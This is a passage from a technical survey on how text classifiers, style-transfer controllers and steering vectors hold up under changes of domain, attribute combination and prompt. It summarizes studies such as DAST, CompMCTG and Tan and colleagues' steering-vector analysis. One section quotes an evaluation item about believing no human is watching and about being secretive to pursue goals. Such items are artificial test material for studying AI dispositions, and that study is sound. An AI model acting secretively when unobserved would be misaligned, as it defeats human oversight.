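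The kind of toxicity also differs between some domains. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025) reports that Portuguese classifiers trained on general social media detected almost no hatred of minorities, which is often implicit, and that classifiers trained on such hatred also failed on general social media. Transfer can work between more similar collections. In *CausalDetox* (2026), steering vectors built from ToxiGen, a hate speech collection, reduced toxicity on another collection, Implicit Hate, and fine-tuning on ToxiGen reduced it slightly more.

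A large language model may be able to judge harm without training on labelled data. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that prompting such a model solves the problem. Fine-tuned classifiers beat prompting on most of 16 datasets in an earlier comparison, and different systems make inconsistent decisions. But that evidence concerns accuracy in general, not the loss from one domain to another. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes work for a 2026 competition on detecting unsafe behaviour, in which a trained classifier's score fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the test data. The team replaced it with a system that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made two simpler checks, whether the request was harmful and whether the model being judged had refused. The new system scored 0.66 and came third, but it failed when the harm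 appeared only in the middle of the model's work, which neither check examined.

Operators who keep a trained filter can at least watch for a change of domain. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones and raises an alarm when their distribution changes. The paper also proposes adjusting the classifier's predictions to the new text after an alarm, but this often failed in the tests.

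## Sentiment control in product categories with little or no training data

A toxicity filter should ignore dialect, because dialect is not part of toxicity. Sentiment is harder to separate from domain, because some domain-specific words are the normal way to express sentiment in their domain. For example, reviewers often call food "delicious" and films "hilarious", but seldom the reverse. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) makes this point about product reviews and adds that labelling data for every domain is impractical. *Domain-Specific Sentiment Word Extraction by Seed Expansion and Pattern Generation* (2013) notes that a positive word in one domain may be neutral or negative in another.

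Unlike the bad grammar in the toxicity experiments, "delicious" is part of the attribute being controlled, so a controller shouldn't drop every word tied to one domain. One that did would be left with general words such as "good" and "terrible", and the railway company's email would repeat "great" without mentioning that the new Sunday train is punctual.

A controller trained on film reviews is also unlikely to favour "punctual". Film reviewers hardly ever use the word, so a contrast like GeDi's may not raise its probability. Any preference for it must come from the main model or from examples in the target domain.

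### Film reviews as a source for restaurant reviews

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Text Style Transfer*, studied how far a large source domain can make up for a small target domain. The task was to reverse a sentence's sentiment while keeping the rest of its content. The source was 344,000 sentences from film reviews. The targets were restaurant reviews from Yelp, product reviews from Amazon and questions from Yahoo Answers. To simulate scarce target data, they also trained with only 1% of the Yelp and Amazon data, about 4,400 and 5,500 sentences respectively.

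The basic model is a small recurrent network, an older design than GPT-2's. An encoder turns the sentence $x$ into a list of numbers $c$, and a decoder writes a sentence from $c$ and a style label $l$. The training data contain no pairs of sentences that differ only in sentiment, so the model learns from two losses:

$$L_{ae} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log p_D(x \mid c, l), \qquad L_{style} = -\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_D(\tilde x \mid c, \tilde l)}\,\log P_C(\tilde l \mid \tilde x)$$

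The reconstruction loss $L_{ae}$ trains the decoder to preserve content by reproducing the original sentence under that sentence's own label. For the style loss, the decoder writes a new sentence $\tilde x$ under the opposite label $\tilde l$, and a fixed classifier $C$ checks whether $\tilde x$ has that sentiment.

With few training examples, the style loss dominates because a classifier needs less data than an encoder and decoder do. The decoder then learns to write strings of sentiment words. ControlGen, an earlier system that uses a similar style classifier, turned a complaint about a cold, greasy pizza into "the food was delicious, delicious, and freaking tasty, delicious".

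Li and colleagues proposed two methods, one for source domains without sentiment labels and one for source domains with them. The first, DAST-C, also reconstructs the source sentences, giving them all the label "unknown". It learns from these sentences how to encode and write text, but learns sentiment only from the target domain.

If the source has the same labels as the target, their fuller model, DAST, learns sentiment from both. It adds a trained vector $d$ for each domain and a separate style classifier for each:

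$$L_{DAST} = \sum_{k \in \{S,T\}} \Big( -\mathbb{E}\,\log p_D(x \mid c, d^k, l) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_D(\tilde x \mid c, d^k, \tilde l)}\,\log P_{C^k}(\tilde l \mid \tilde x) \Big)$$

$S$ and $T$ are the source and target domains, which share the encoder, the decoder and the label vectors. The model can therefore learn from film reviews that "fantastic" is positive. The domain vector lets the same positive label produce "hilarious" for a film and "delicious" for a meal.

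The table gives the results with 1% of the target data. Style accuracy is the share of rewrites that a target-domain classifier labels as having the new sentiment. Overlap is a BLEU score from 0 to 100 that compares a rewrite's word sequences with those of a human-written rewrite. "Fine-tuning" means training on film reviews and then on the target data.

| System | Yelp: style accuracy | Yelp: overlap | Amazon: style accuracy | Amazon: overlap |
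|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlGen, target data only | 98.5% | 3.7 | 83.2% | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.7% | 13.9 | 89.2% | 11.3 |
| DAST-C | 90.3% | 17.8 | 78.2% | 20.1 |
| DAST | 92.6% | 20.1 | 82.7% | 21.0 |

With all the Yelp data, ControlGen reached an overlap of 25.5 without film reviews and DAST reached 26.3 with them, so the film reviews made little difference. With only 1% of the Yelp data, adding the film reviews raised the overlap from 3.7 to 20.1.

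Style accuracy alone is a poor way to rank these systems. ControlGen, used here as a native controller with little training data, scored higher on Yelp with 1% of the data than with all of it (98.5% against 91.5%), because a string of praise words is easy to recognise as praise. Human judges preferred DAST's rewrites to ControlGen's for style (56.2% to 13.3%) and overall quality (81.1% to 4.9%), but they preferred human rewrites to DAST's (59.2% to 16.9%).

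The film reviews helped mainly by giving the model practice in writing. Without sentiment labels, they raised the overlap on Yelp to 17.8, and the labels added only 2.3 points. When Li and colleagues replaced the reviews with 900,000 unlabelled sentences from Yahoo Answers, DAST-C reached 19.6. Current language models already get this practice in pre-training, so a controller now needs less source data than the experiment suggests.

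### Errors from imported words

The danger of borrowing from film reviews is a rewrite like "The pizza is dramatic!", which Li and colleagues made up to illustrate the problem. They measured it by removing parts of DAST and asking a second classifier, trained to tell film reviews from Yelp reviews, which domain each rewrite belonged to:

| Version, with 1% of the Yelp data | Judged to be a Yelp review | Style accuracy |
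|---|---|---|
| Full DAST | 97.0% | 92.6% |
| Without domain vectors | 83.9% | 90.9% |
| Without separate classifiers | 91.4% | 83.8% |
| Without either | 73.8% | 80.6% |

The last version only pools the two collections. About a quarter of its rewrites looked more like film reviews than restaurant reviews, and it was 12 points worse at changing the sentiment. The two failures probably share a cause, since praise meant for a film doesn't read as praise when applied to a pizza. The domain vectors did more to keep the text in the right domain, and the separate classifiers did more for sentiment.

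Few of the printed examples contain an obvious film word. The fine-tuned system called a pizza "professional, friendly", which misapplies restaurant vocabulary. It also changed "intelligent answers" to "entertaining answers" when rewriting a question, which may reflect the influence of film reviews.

A more likely example of source-domain content carrying over comes from a formality test, in which the source was Yahoo answers about entertainment and relationships and the target was Enron office emails. Asked to make an invitation to Austin more formal, the fine-tuned system wrote "you will need to go in bed with him," while DAST wrote "yes, you will need to visit us in austin." After training on 6,000 of the emails, DAST also had higher style accuracy on them, at 91.6% against 81.6% for the fine-tuned system.

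Li and colleagues did not test DAST without any target data. With their smallest sample, about 400 sentences, DAST still changed the sentiment reasonably well, while the model trained on those sentences alone produced nonsense.

### Unseen combinations of sentiment and category

A controller can have plenty of examples of a product category but none with the sentiment it has to produce. For example, a shop might have collected praise and complaints about books but only complaints about clothing. Its data would include positive text and text about clothing, but no examples of how people praise a jacket. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces CompMCTG, a benchmark for this situation. A controller trains on some combinations of attributes and then has to write text with the others, though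 each individual attribute appears in its training data.

The benchmark has four datasets, two of which treat the product category or topic as an attribute. Amazon combines two sentiments with six categories (books, clothing, music, electronics, films and sports). Mixture combines two sentiments with reviews of films, hotels, tablets and cars. Fyelp contains restaurant reviews and combines sentiment with five cuisines, tense and the reviewer's gender, which gives 40 combinations. YELP also contains restaurant reviews, but varies only sentiment, tense and grammatical person.

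Three protocols decide which combinations stay out of training:

- Hold-out removes a single combination. Zhong and colleagues repeat the test for every combination and average the results.
- ACD, short for attribute compound divergence, removes half of the combinations and chooses them to make the two halves as different as possible.
- Few-shot keeps only as many combinations as it takes for every attribute value to appear at least once. For Fyelp, that is 5 of the 40.

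To measure how different the halves are, ACD counts how often each pair of attribute values, such as "negative" and "Mexican", occurs in each half. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the frequencies of pair $i$ among the seen and unseen combinations, the divergence is

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\, q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

which is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the halves share no pair. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how the two halves are weighed. A search procedure then looks for splits with a high $D$. The choice matters, because with random halves of Fyelp the gap between seen and unseen combinations was near zero for two of the systems, and with ACD it was 5.65% and 1.97% of the seen score. On Amazon and Mixture, ACD has nothing to choose between. Each combination there is a single pair, so the halves never share one and $D$ is always 1. Zhong and colleagues use the few-shot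 splits for these two datasets instead.

In the few-shot protocol for Amazon and Mixture, each category appears in training with only one sentiment. In one Mixture split, the training reviews of films, hotels and tablets are all negative, and those of cars are all positive. A controller trained on this split could learn to equate positive text with text about cars.

### How much each kind of controller lost

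Zhong and colleagues tested eight controllers on GPT-2 Medium, as well as LLaMA-2 7B and GPT-3.5 with five worked examples in the prompt. They trained separate classifiers on each dataset to check the attributes. The table averages their results by type of controller, across all attributes and all four datasets. Each cell gives accuracy on seen combinations, then on unseen ones.

| Type of controller | Hold-out | ACD | Few-shot |
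|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all attributes together (4 systems) | 76.6 → 73.1% | 74.5 → 63.9% | 74.8 → 57.3% |
| Separate modules for each attribute (2) | 79.2 → 52.8% | 81.9 → 49.8% | 86.5 → 51.6% |
| Classifier acting during writing (2) | 50.2 → 41.4% | 49.7 → 40.5% | 50.5 → 40.6% |
| Language model with examples in the prompt (2) | 59.6 → 45.0% | 60.1 → 45.9% | 59.7 → 46.2% |

Guessing would score 40.8%, so several of these controllers lost all control on unseen combinations. PPLM had the smallest relative loss of all ten systems, but only because its average accuracy of 40.9% was barely above guessing. Zhong and colleagues call its accuracy unusable.

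The controllers trained on all attributes together were the most robust. Their native score, from when Zhong and colleagues trained them on every combination, averaged 76.7%. Their average was less than 4 points lower with one combination missing and about 19 points lower on the few-shot splits. The few-shot training sets are also smaller, but accuracy on seen combinations barely changed, so most of the 19-point loss comes from the missing combinations.

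The controllers with separate modules did very well on combinations seen in training and much worse on the others. They map the texts for each attribute to a region of a shared space and generate text from where the regions overlap. Zhong and colleagues plotted this space for one of these controllers, Distributional Lens, after training it on the Mixture split above. The regions overlapped only for combinations in the training data, so the controller had no usable overlap from which to generate positive film reviews.

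The other system, Prior, ranked first for sentiment control in Lorandi and Belz's averaged scores. In the Amazon hold-out test, its category accuracy fell only from 79.5% to 71.0%, but its sentiment accuracy fell from 83.8% to 25.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When asked for praise of clothing after training only on complaints about clothing, it evidently tended to write another complaint, because it had learned to associate the category with that sentiment.

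The controllers trained on all attributes together make a milder version of this error in the few-shot tests. CTRL here is GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned with control codes. Contrastive Prefix trains a short prefix for each attribute, and DCG converts the attribute words into a trained prompt.

| System and dataset | Sentiment, seen → unseen | Category, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, Amazon | 88.6 → 76.5% | 70.3 → 67.9% |
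| Contrastive Prefix, Amazon | 92.9 → 82.7% | 77.1 → 54.3% |
| DCG, Amazon | 91.7 → 69.9% | 76.6 → 66.7% |
| CTRL, Mixture | 68.7 → 61.2% | 85.5 → 74.2% |
| Contrastive Prefix, Mixture | 74.1 → 52.5% | 94.1 → 63.4% |
| DCG, Mixture | 71.6 → 40.3% | 95.2 → 83.8% |

On Amazon, when the requested sentiment and category conflicted with the training data, CTRL and DCG mostly kept the category and lost more of the sentiment. DCG did the same on Mixture, where its sentiment accuracy fell below chance. Contrastive Prefix lost more of the category on both datasets.

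The poor results for the two language models are weak evidence about prompting in general. The prompts replaced attribute values with codes, such as "cuisine-0" for Asian food, so the models had to work out the meanings from five examples. A user could instead ask in plain words for a positive review of a jacket. For unseen combinations, Zhong and colleagues drew the examples at random from the training set. In the Amazon hold-out test, only one of the 11 remaining combinations has the requested category, so most prompts wouldn't have included an example from it. GPT-3.5 chose the right category 18.1% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing, while its sentiment accuracy stayed at about 75%.

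### Rehearsing new combinations during training

Zhong and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Meta-MCTG, which makes a controller practise on new combinations while it trains. At each step it draws one batch of texts, $B_{train}$, and a second batch, $B_{comp}$, that recombines the same attributes. If the first contains positive book reviews and negative clothing reviews, the second might contain negative book reviews and positive clothing reviews. Both come from the training set. The method makes a trial update on the first batch and then measures how well the updated controller does on the second:

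$$\theta_1 = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; B_{train}), \qquad L_{total} = L(\theta; B_{train}) + \lambda\, L(\theta_1; B_{comp})$$

Here $\theta$ is the controller's parameters, $\alpha$ is the size of the trial step and $\lambda$, usually 0.01, is the weight of the rehearsal. The real update then reduces $L_{total}$. This favours changes that help with the first batch without harming the recombined one, such as learning what praise has in common across categories.

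The method improved accuracy on unseen combinations in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest gain was 3.64 points, for CTRL on the YELP dataset. Gains ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 points on Amazon and from 1.0 to 2.8 on Mixture. The average gain over all 18 comparisons was 0.9 points, roughly a quarter of the original average gap of 3.4 points between seen and unseen combinations.

Rehearsal can't help in the few-shot tests, where the loss is greatest. If every clothing review in the training set is a complaint, there is no praise of clothing to rehearse with. A shop would have to collect some, or use a model that can already generate it.

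### Newer models on the same benchmark

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, reran parts of CompMCTG with Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) and two sizes of GPT-2. Their controller passes the attributes through a concept code, a short list of numbers that small classifiers take as input. During training, an encoder computes the code from a real review. When the system generates text, there is no review to encode, so the code must come from another source.

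An obvious way to control the attributes of generated text is to search for a code that the classifiers label with the requested attributes. On Fyelp this scored between 41.5% and 46.9%, even for combinations seen in training, while guessing scored 42.5%. The search found codes that the classifiers labeled as requested, but these were 3 to 7 times as far from the training codes as those that worked, and the text became incoherent, with one sample consisting largely of the words "class" and "kids".

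Bing and Shao got better results from a small network that predicts the average code for each combination of labels. In the hold-out tests, it usually beat a code taken from one real review with the right attributes, by 3.3 to 12.3 points, because averaging removes the incidental features of individual reviews.

With these predicted codes, the larger model's score fell less on unseen combinations. On Fyelp, Llama 3.2 scored 81.7% on seen combinations and 76.1% on an unseen one, while the smallest GPT-2 fell from 67.7% to 55.2%. When half of the combinations were unseen, Llama 3.2 scored 69.5%. Model size matters here as much as method, since at the size of GPT-2 Medium the new controller scored 61.5% in the hold-out test, below the 68.7% of CTRL with Meta-MCTG.

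The hold-out figures come from only one unseen combination, which can be misleading. Bing and Shao held out positive clothing reviews from the Amazon data and tested the smallest GPT-2. Accuracy averaged over sentiment and category rose from 76.5% on seen combinations to 78.1% on the unseen one, but category accuracy fell from 74.3% to 61.2% while sentiment accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.9%. The sentiment figure deserves little trust because the evaluator tends to classify damaged text as positive. It scored the failed search method at 99.4% for sentiment, although only 9.7% of that method's texts had the right category. Zhong and colleagues avoid this error by holding out every combination in turn, so that positive and negative targets balance.

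These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and Bing and Shao controlled them with trained codes rather than instructions. Their results are evidence that a better base model narrows the gap for fine-tuned controllers, but they don't show whether a large model following a plain request has a gap at all.

### Changing the category under a sentiment classifier

Several of the controllers above, and most of the scores, depend on a sentiment classifier. In *CAT-Gen*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a classifier relies on the product category. They rewrote reviews from one category into another, aiming to preserve the sentiment, and checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. A classifier that had learned sentiment itself should give the same prediction for a positive review of a knife and a positive review of a phone case.

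The experiments used Amazon reviews of up to 25 tokens from ten categories. The sentiment classifier was trained on 80,000 positive and 80,000 negative reviews and was 91.9% accurate on ordinary test reviews. The rewriting model first learned to copy reviews, then to change their category, guided by a category classifier. That classifier's training data had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews to keep it from confusing category with sentiment. The system rewrote each review for the other categories and kept the version on which the sentiment classifier did worst.

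The classifier's accuracy fell as the system had more categories to choose from, but Wang and colleagues show this only as a graph and give no overall count of changed answers. They do give figures for 1,000 rewrites, which they selected because the classifier got them all wrong. When they retrained the same kind of classifier from scratch, it got 49.3% of these right, and a classifier with a different design got 51.5%. About half of the errors were therefore specific to the original trained classifier, and the rest persisted. The retrained classifier did better on examples from two earlier methods that had fooled the original by swapping individual words, getting 84.7% and 82.9% right.

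Adding rewritten reviews to the training data raised accuracy on such rewrites from 49.3% to 92.5%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at about 92%. Adding the word-swapped reviews instead barely helped, giving accuracies of 52.7% and 51.2%. As with the dialect examples for image filters, adding training data worked when it came from the same process as the test data.

Wang and colleagues weakened the experiment by assuming that the sentiment survived each rewrite and keeping the original label. In some of their own examples, the sentiment changed. A complaint that a book was "lacking in good directions" became a kitchen review that was "covered in good directions", so the classifier's switch from negative to positive looks reasonable. In another, a reader praised a mystery for being "not as predictable as some", and the clothing version was "not as predictable as pictured". That is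 a fault in a garment, so the classifier was arguably right to call the review negative.

The rewriting model kept a phrase whose sentiment depends on the category, much as "unpredictable" is praise for a plot but a complaint about a train service. A classifier's answer can therefore change because it relies on a cue or because the review's sentiment really changed, and the second cause could explain many of the errors in the persistent half. To separate the two, people would have to label the rewritten reviews, and a changed answer should count against the classifier only if they judged the sentiment unchanged.

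## Steering vectors when the prompt changes

Besides changes of topic, such as from books to clothing, a controller in everyday use also encounters a smaller change, when the same request arrives under different instructions. The railway company might build a steering vector for cheerfulness while its chatbot runs under a neutral system message (the standing instruction that an operator gives a model). If a manager later adds a line asking for a sober tone, the vector has to work against that line.

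Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran the first systematic test of steering vectors under changed prompts, building vectors under one prompt and applying them under others. Only the instructions changed, while the questions kept the same subject matter and multiple-choice format, so this is a much milder change of domain than going from film reviews to emails.

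### Forty traits under changing instructions

Most of the 40 datasets came from a collection in which a language model wrote about 1,000 questions for each of more than 100 traits, such as an interest in music, politically liberal views or a wish to acquire power. Tan and colleagues added datasets on truthfulness and on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks. They used 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose settings and 50% to test it.

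In the dataset about believing that no human is watching, one question asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better by being secretive. The options are "(A): No" and "(B): Yes", and B is the answer that shows the trait. To build the vector, Tan and colleagues ran the model on each question twice, once with each letter filled in as the answer, and recorded the activation at the letter. The vector is the usual average difference, except that the two sides of each pair differ only in the answer. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

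The neutral prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and concise assistant. Other prompts told it to have the trait ("You believe you are not being watched by humans") or to lack it. This instruction appeared either in the system message or at the start of the user's message. Tan and colleagues tested four changes:

| Prompt used to build the vector | Prompt used to test it |
|---|---|
| Neutral | User's message encourages the trait |
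| Neutral | User's message discourages the trait |
| System message encourages the trait | User's message discourages it |
| System message discourages the trait | User's message encourages it |

### Steerability and anti-steerability

The experiment needs no evaluator, because the model's preference can be read from its own scores for the two letters. Tan and colleagues subtract one score from the other:

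$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

Here $y_+$ is the letter of the answer with the trait and $y_-$ is the other letter, so a positive $m$ means that the model prefers the answer with the trait. They measured $m$ at seven steering strengths $\lambda$ between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Steerability is the slope of that line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the slope is

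$$s = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, m_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

In an invented example with only three strengths, suppose the preference on one question is −1.0 at strength −1, 0.5 without steering and 2.6 at strength 1. The steerability is (1.0 + 2.6)/2 = 1.8. If the model chooses only between the two letters, the probability of the answer with the trait rises from 27% to 62% to 93%.

On another question, the preference might be 1.0, 0.6 and 0.0 at the same strengths. The slope is −0.5, so steering towards the trait makes the model less likely to choose it. Tan and colleagues call this anti-steerability. The average slope over the two questions is still 0.65, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that the vector works.

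Earlier studies had mostly reported averages across questions. Tan and colleagues computed the slope for each question separately, under the same neutral prompt they had used to build the vector, and found that it varied widely in every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that the vector moved those answers in the wrong direction.

Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets and found that the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a poor choice of layer didn't cause the poor results. They suggest that some datasets may be too small or badly written, that a model may not represent some traits as a single direction, or that it may treat what people regard as one trait as several separate ones.

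### The answer's letter and wording

In many of the hard-to-steer datasets, the slopes fell into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. This suggests that something other than the trait divides the questions. Tan and colleagues checked whether it mattered if the answer with the trait was A or B and, where the answers were "Yes" and "No", which word expressed the trait. These two features explained a large part of the variation in steerability for some datasets but left most of it unexplained for others.

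Steering vectors can work better when the answer that shows the trait has a particular label, an effect called steerability bias. Vectors tended to work better when the trait answer was "Yes", though the size of the difference varied between datasets. There was no general preference for A or B. The vector for accepting a change to a neutral goal worked better when the trait answer was B, and a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A.

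Unlike cues such as bad grammar in toxic comments, the letter was not correlated with the attribute in the training data. Tan and colleagues balanced the data so that the trait answer was equally often A and B, and equally often "Yes" and "No". This balancing keeps a simple preference for a letter out of the vector. Let $c$ be the part of an activation difference that comes from the trait, and $d$ the part that comes from answering A instead of B. The difference is $c + d$ when the trait answer is A and $c - d$ when it is B, so with equal numbers of each, the average is $c$.

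But even a vector equal to $c$ has to raise the score of A on one question and of B on the next. The later layers must map the trait to the right letter, and they may not do this equally well in both cases. The cancellation may also be incomplete, because $d$ may differ in size between the two halves of the data. Tan and colleagues didn't trace the mechanism, so either explanation could be right.

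Calibration, a common remedy for models that favour one answer letter, doesn't correct steerability bias. It estimates how much a model prefers A in general and subtracts that amount from its scores. If the preference follows the line $m = b + s\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the steering strength, calibration changes the intercept $b$, but steerability bias is a difference in the slope $s$.

Letters and answer words are easy to check because a multiple-choice test has so few of them. In free text, a vector's effect might similarly depend on the opening words of a reply or the length of the request, and Tan and colleagues expect other biases of this kind.

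### What happened under the changed prompts

For each prompt change, Tan and colleagues compared a dataset's steerability under the original and new prompts. The table gives the rank correlations, including some with the unsteered model's behaviour. The "shift in unsteered preference" is the difference in $m$ between the two prompts when no vector is added.

| Quantities compared | Llama 2 | Qwen 1.5 |
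|---|---|---|
| Steerability under original and changed prompts | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Variation between questions under original and changed prompts | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Shift in unsteered preference, and share of steerability kept | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Shift in unsteered preference, and similarity of the two prompts' own vectors | −0.63 | −0.86 |

The first row is fairly encouraging for using a vector under several prompts. A vector that worked well under the neutral prompt usually also worked well under instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and a poor vector stayed poor. But a rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. On average the vectors did work less well under changed prompts, particularly on Qwen, and some datasets departed far from the general pattern.

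The same traits also tended to be steerable in both models, although the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The correlation in steerability between them was 0.77 under the original prompt and 0.59 under changed ones. Under the original prompt, largely the same traits were also steerable in Gemma-2-2B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But every model answered the same questions, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a trait is hard to steer or the questions measure it badly.

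To measure how much of its effect a vector kept, they divided its slope by that of the native controller, here a vector built under the new prompt. They didn't need to subtract a baseline first, because a slope already measures change from the unsteered model. They also rescaled all the vectors for a trait to the same length, so that a vector wouldn't look better just because it was longer.

Vectors kept more of their effect when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the two prompts. This is plausible because a prompt that hardly changes the model's answers probably changes its activations little, and the same vector should then have a similar effect. But the relation is weak. Based on the squared correlations, it accounts for about 7% of the variation in ranks on Llama and 21% on Qwen, even after Tan and colleagues excluded cases with very low steerability, where the ratio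 would be mostly noise.

They consider the relation a problem because people often want a vector to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show. Their measurement supports a narrower version of this concern, because it compares the model's behaviour under two prompts rather than its usual behaviour with the desired one. A vector could therefore push a model far from its usual behaviour and still transfer well between two prompts that don't change that behaviour. The greater risk is a prompt that does change it, such as when an operator builds a politeness vector under a neutral prompt and relies on it after a user has told the model to be rude.

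### One direction for every prompt

These results bear on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model represents each basic concept as a single direction in its activations, the same in every context. Let $f(a)$ be the model's preference for the trait when the activation is $a$. For a small steering strength,

$$f(a + \lambda v) \approx f(a) + \lambda\, \nabla f(a)\cdot v$$

so the steerability at $a$ is roughly $\nabla f(a)\cdot v$, where $\nabla f(a)$ is the direction in which the preference rises fastest. If $f$ were linear everywhere, this direction would be the same at every $a$, and a vector would have the same steerability under every prompt. Any smooth function looks linear close to a single point, however. Successful steering under the prompt that produced the vector is therefore evidence only of local linearity, as Tan and colleagues point out, and tests under other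 prompts are needed to find out whether the direction is global.

Many steering directions keep much of their effect under new instructions, which would be surprising if each direction held only locally, but the effect is seldom identical. A difference in the slope of the effect between prompts doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis that the prompts share a direction, since the model could represent the trait in the same way everywhere and still vary in how it turns the trait into an answer letter. The vector could also be a poor estimate of a direction that does exist.

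Stronger evidence against fixed directions comes from longer conversations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a simple classifier on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to find a direction that separates true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Afterward, false answers lay further toward the "factual" end of this direction than true ones.

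A direction that separates true answers from false ones might represent the answer the model is expected to give instead of the truth. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples, where the expected answer is the false one, to the training data and found a direction that still worked on them. In longer conversations it still reversed, but only for questions about the conversation's topic. In a conversation about the model's consciousness, it reversed for questions such as whether the model has experiences, while answers about basic science kept roughly the same positions along it. Replaying a conversation that another model had written was enough to cause the reversal. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

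They also report that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They chose extreme conversations, including one in which the model comes to describe itself as a god. The changes may be smaller in ordinary use, but a vector that passes a test on single questions could still behave differently 20 messages into a conversation.

### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

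Tan and colleagues found that steerability depends mostly on the dataset but didn't establish which feature of a dataset matters. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for that feature in the activations used to build the vector. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a fuller account. Both use 36 of the same datasets and Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. They count a question as anti-steerable if steering at strength 1 lowers the preference for the trait. About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

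One predictor of how well steering works is directional agreement, the mean cosine similarity between the steering vector and each question's activation difference. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

A steering vector's length also reflects how closely the differences it averages agree in direction, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. In the most steerable datasets, an individual difference was about twice as long as the vector, and in the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, their mean cosine with the vector is roughly the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least.

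The thesis treats steerability bias as one case of such disagreement. In the notation above, if the letter's part $d$ is perpendicular to the trait's part $c$ and twice as long, each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with the average, even though the average is exactly $c$.

The other predictor is separability. The thesis projects every activation onto the line through the average activation for trait answers and the average for the others, and computes the discriminability index

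$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the two averages along the line and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations. With averages at 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 0.4, $d'$ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1, and if the values follow a bell curve, about 31% of the trait answers lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. Higher values of $d'$ also went with stronger and more reliable steering.

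In the hard-to-steer datasets, classifiers trained to tell the two groups apart found directions that separated them almost completely. This is weak evidence that the average difference missed a usable direction, because the classifiers had 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a dividing plane nearly always exists even for randomly labelled points.

Part of the link between agreement and steerability comes from vector length. The thesis multiplies each vector by the same strength without equalising their lengths, so a dataset with high agreement produces a longer vector and a stronger push. Length matters less for the share of questions that moved the wrong way, because that share depends on the direction of the change and not its size. Directional agreement predicted that share too.

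Better training prompts didn't solve the problem. The thesis compares seven ways of building each vector, using different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the trait, and five worked examples. Depending on the method, between 29% and 43% of the questions moved the wrong way. Vectors for the same trait had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so some pairs were almost at right angles, but their average effects were similar. This may explain why, in Tan and colleagues' results, a shift in the model's unsteered behaviour went with a large change in the vector's direction but a much smaller loss of effect. More data wouldn't help much either, since for most datasets a vector built from 150 questions was almost identical to one built from 500.

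All seven kinds of vector were tested on the same format, which may have favoured the one built with that format. The thesis concludes from correlations on one model that unreliability comes from how the model represents the trait, not from the wording of the training prompt. It calls for methods more flexible than adding a constant vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and to 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

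$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

where $\mu$ is the steering vector and the denominator is the total variance of the activations within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and between 0.69 and 0.82 for the individual models. It remained at 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. Directional agreement did almost as well. The ratio contains the vector's length, so the mechanical link applies here too wherever vectors keep their natural length.

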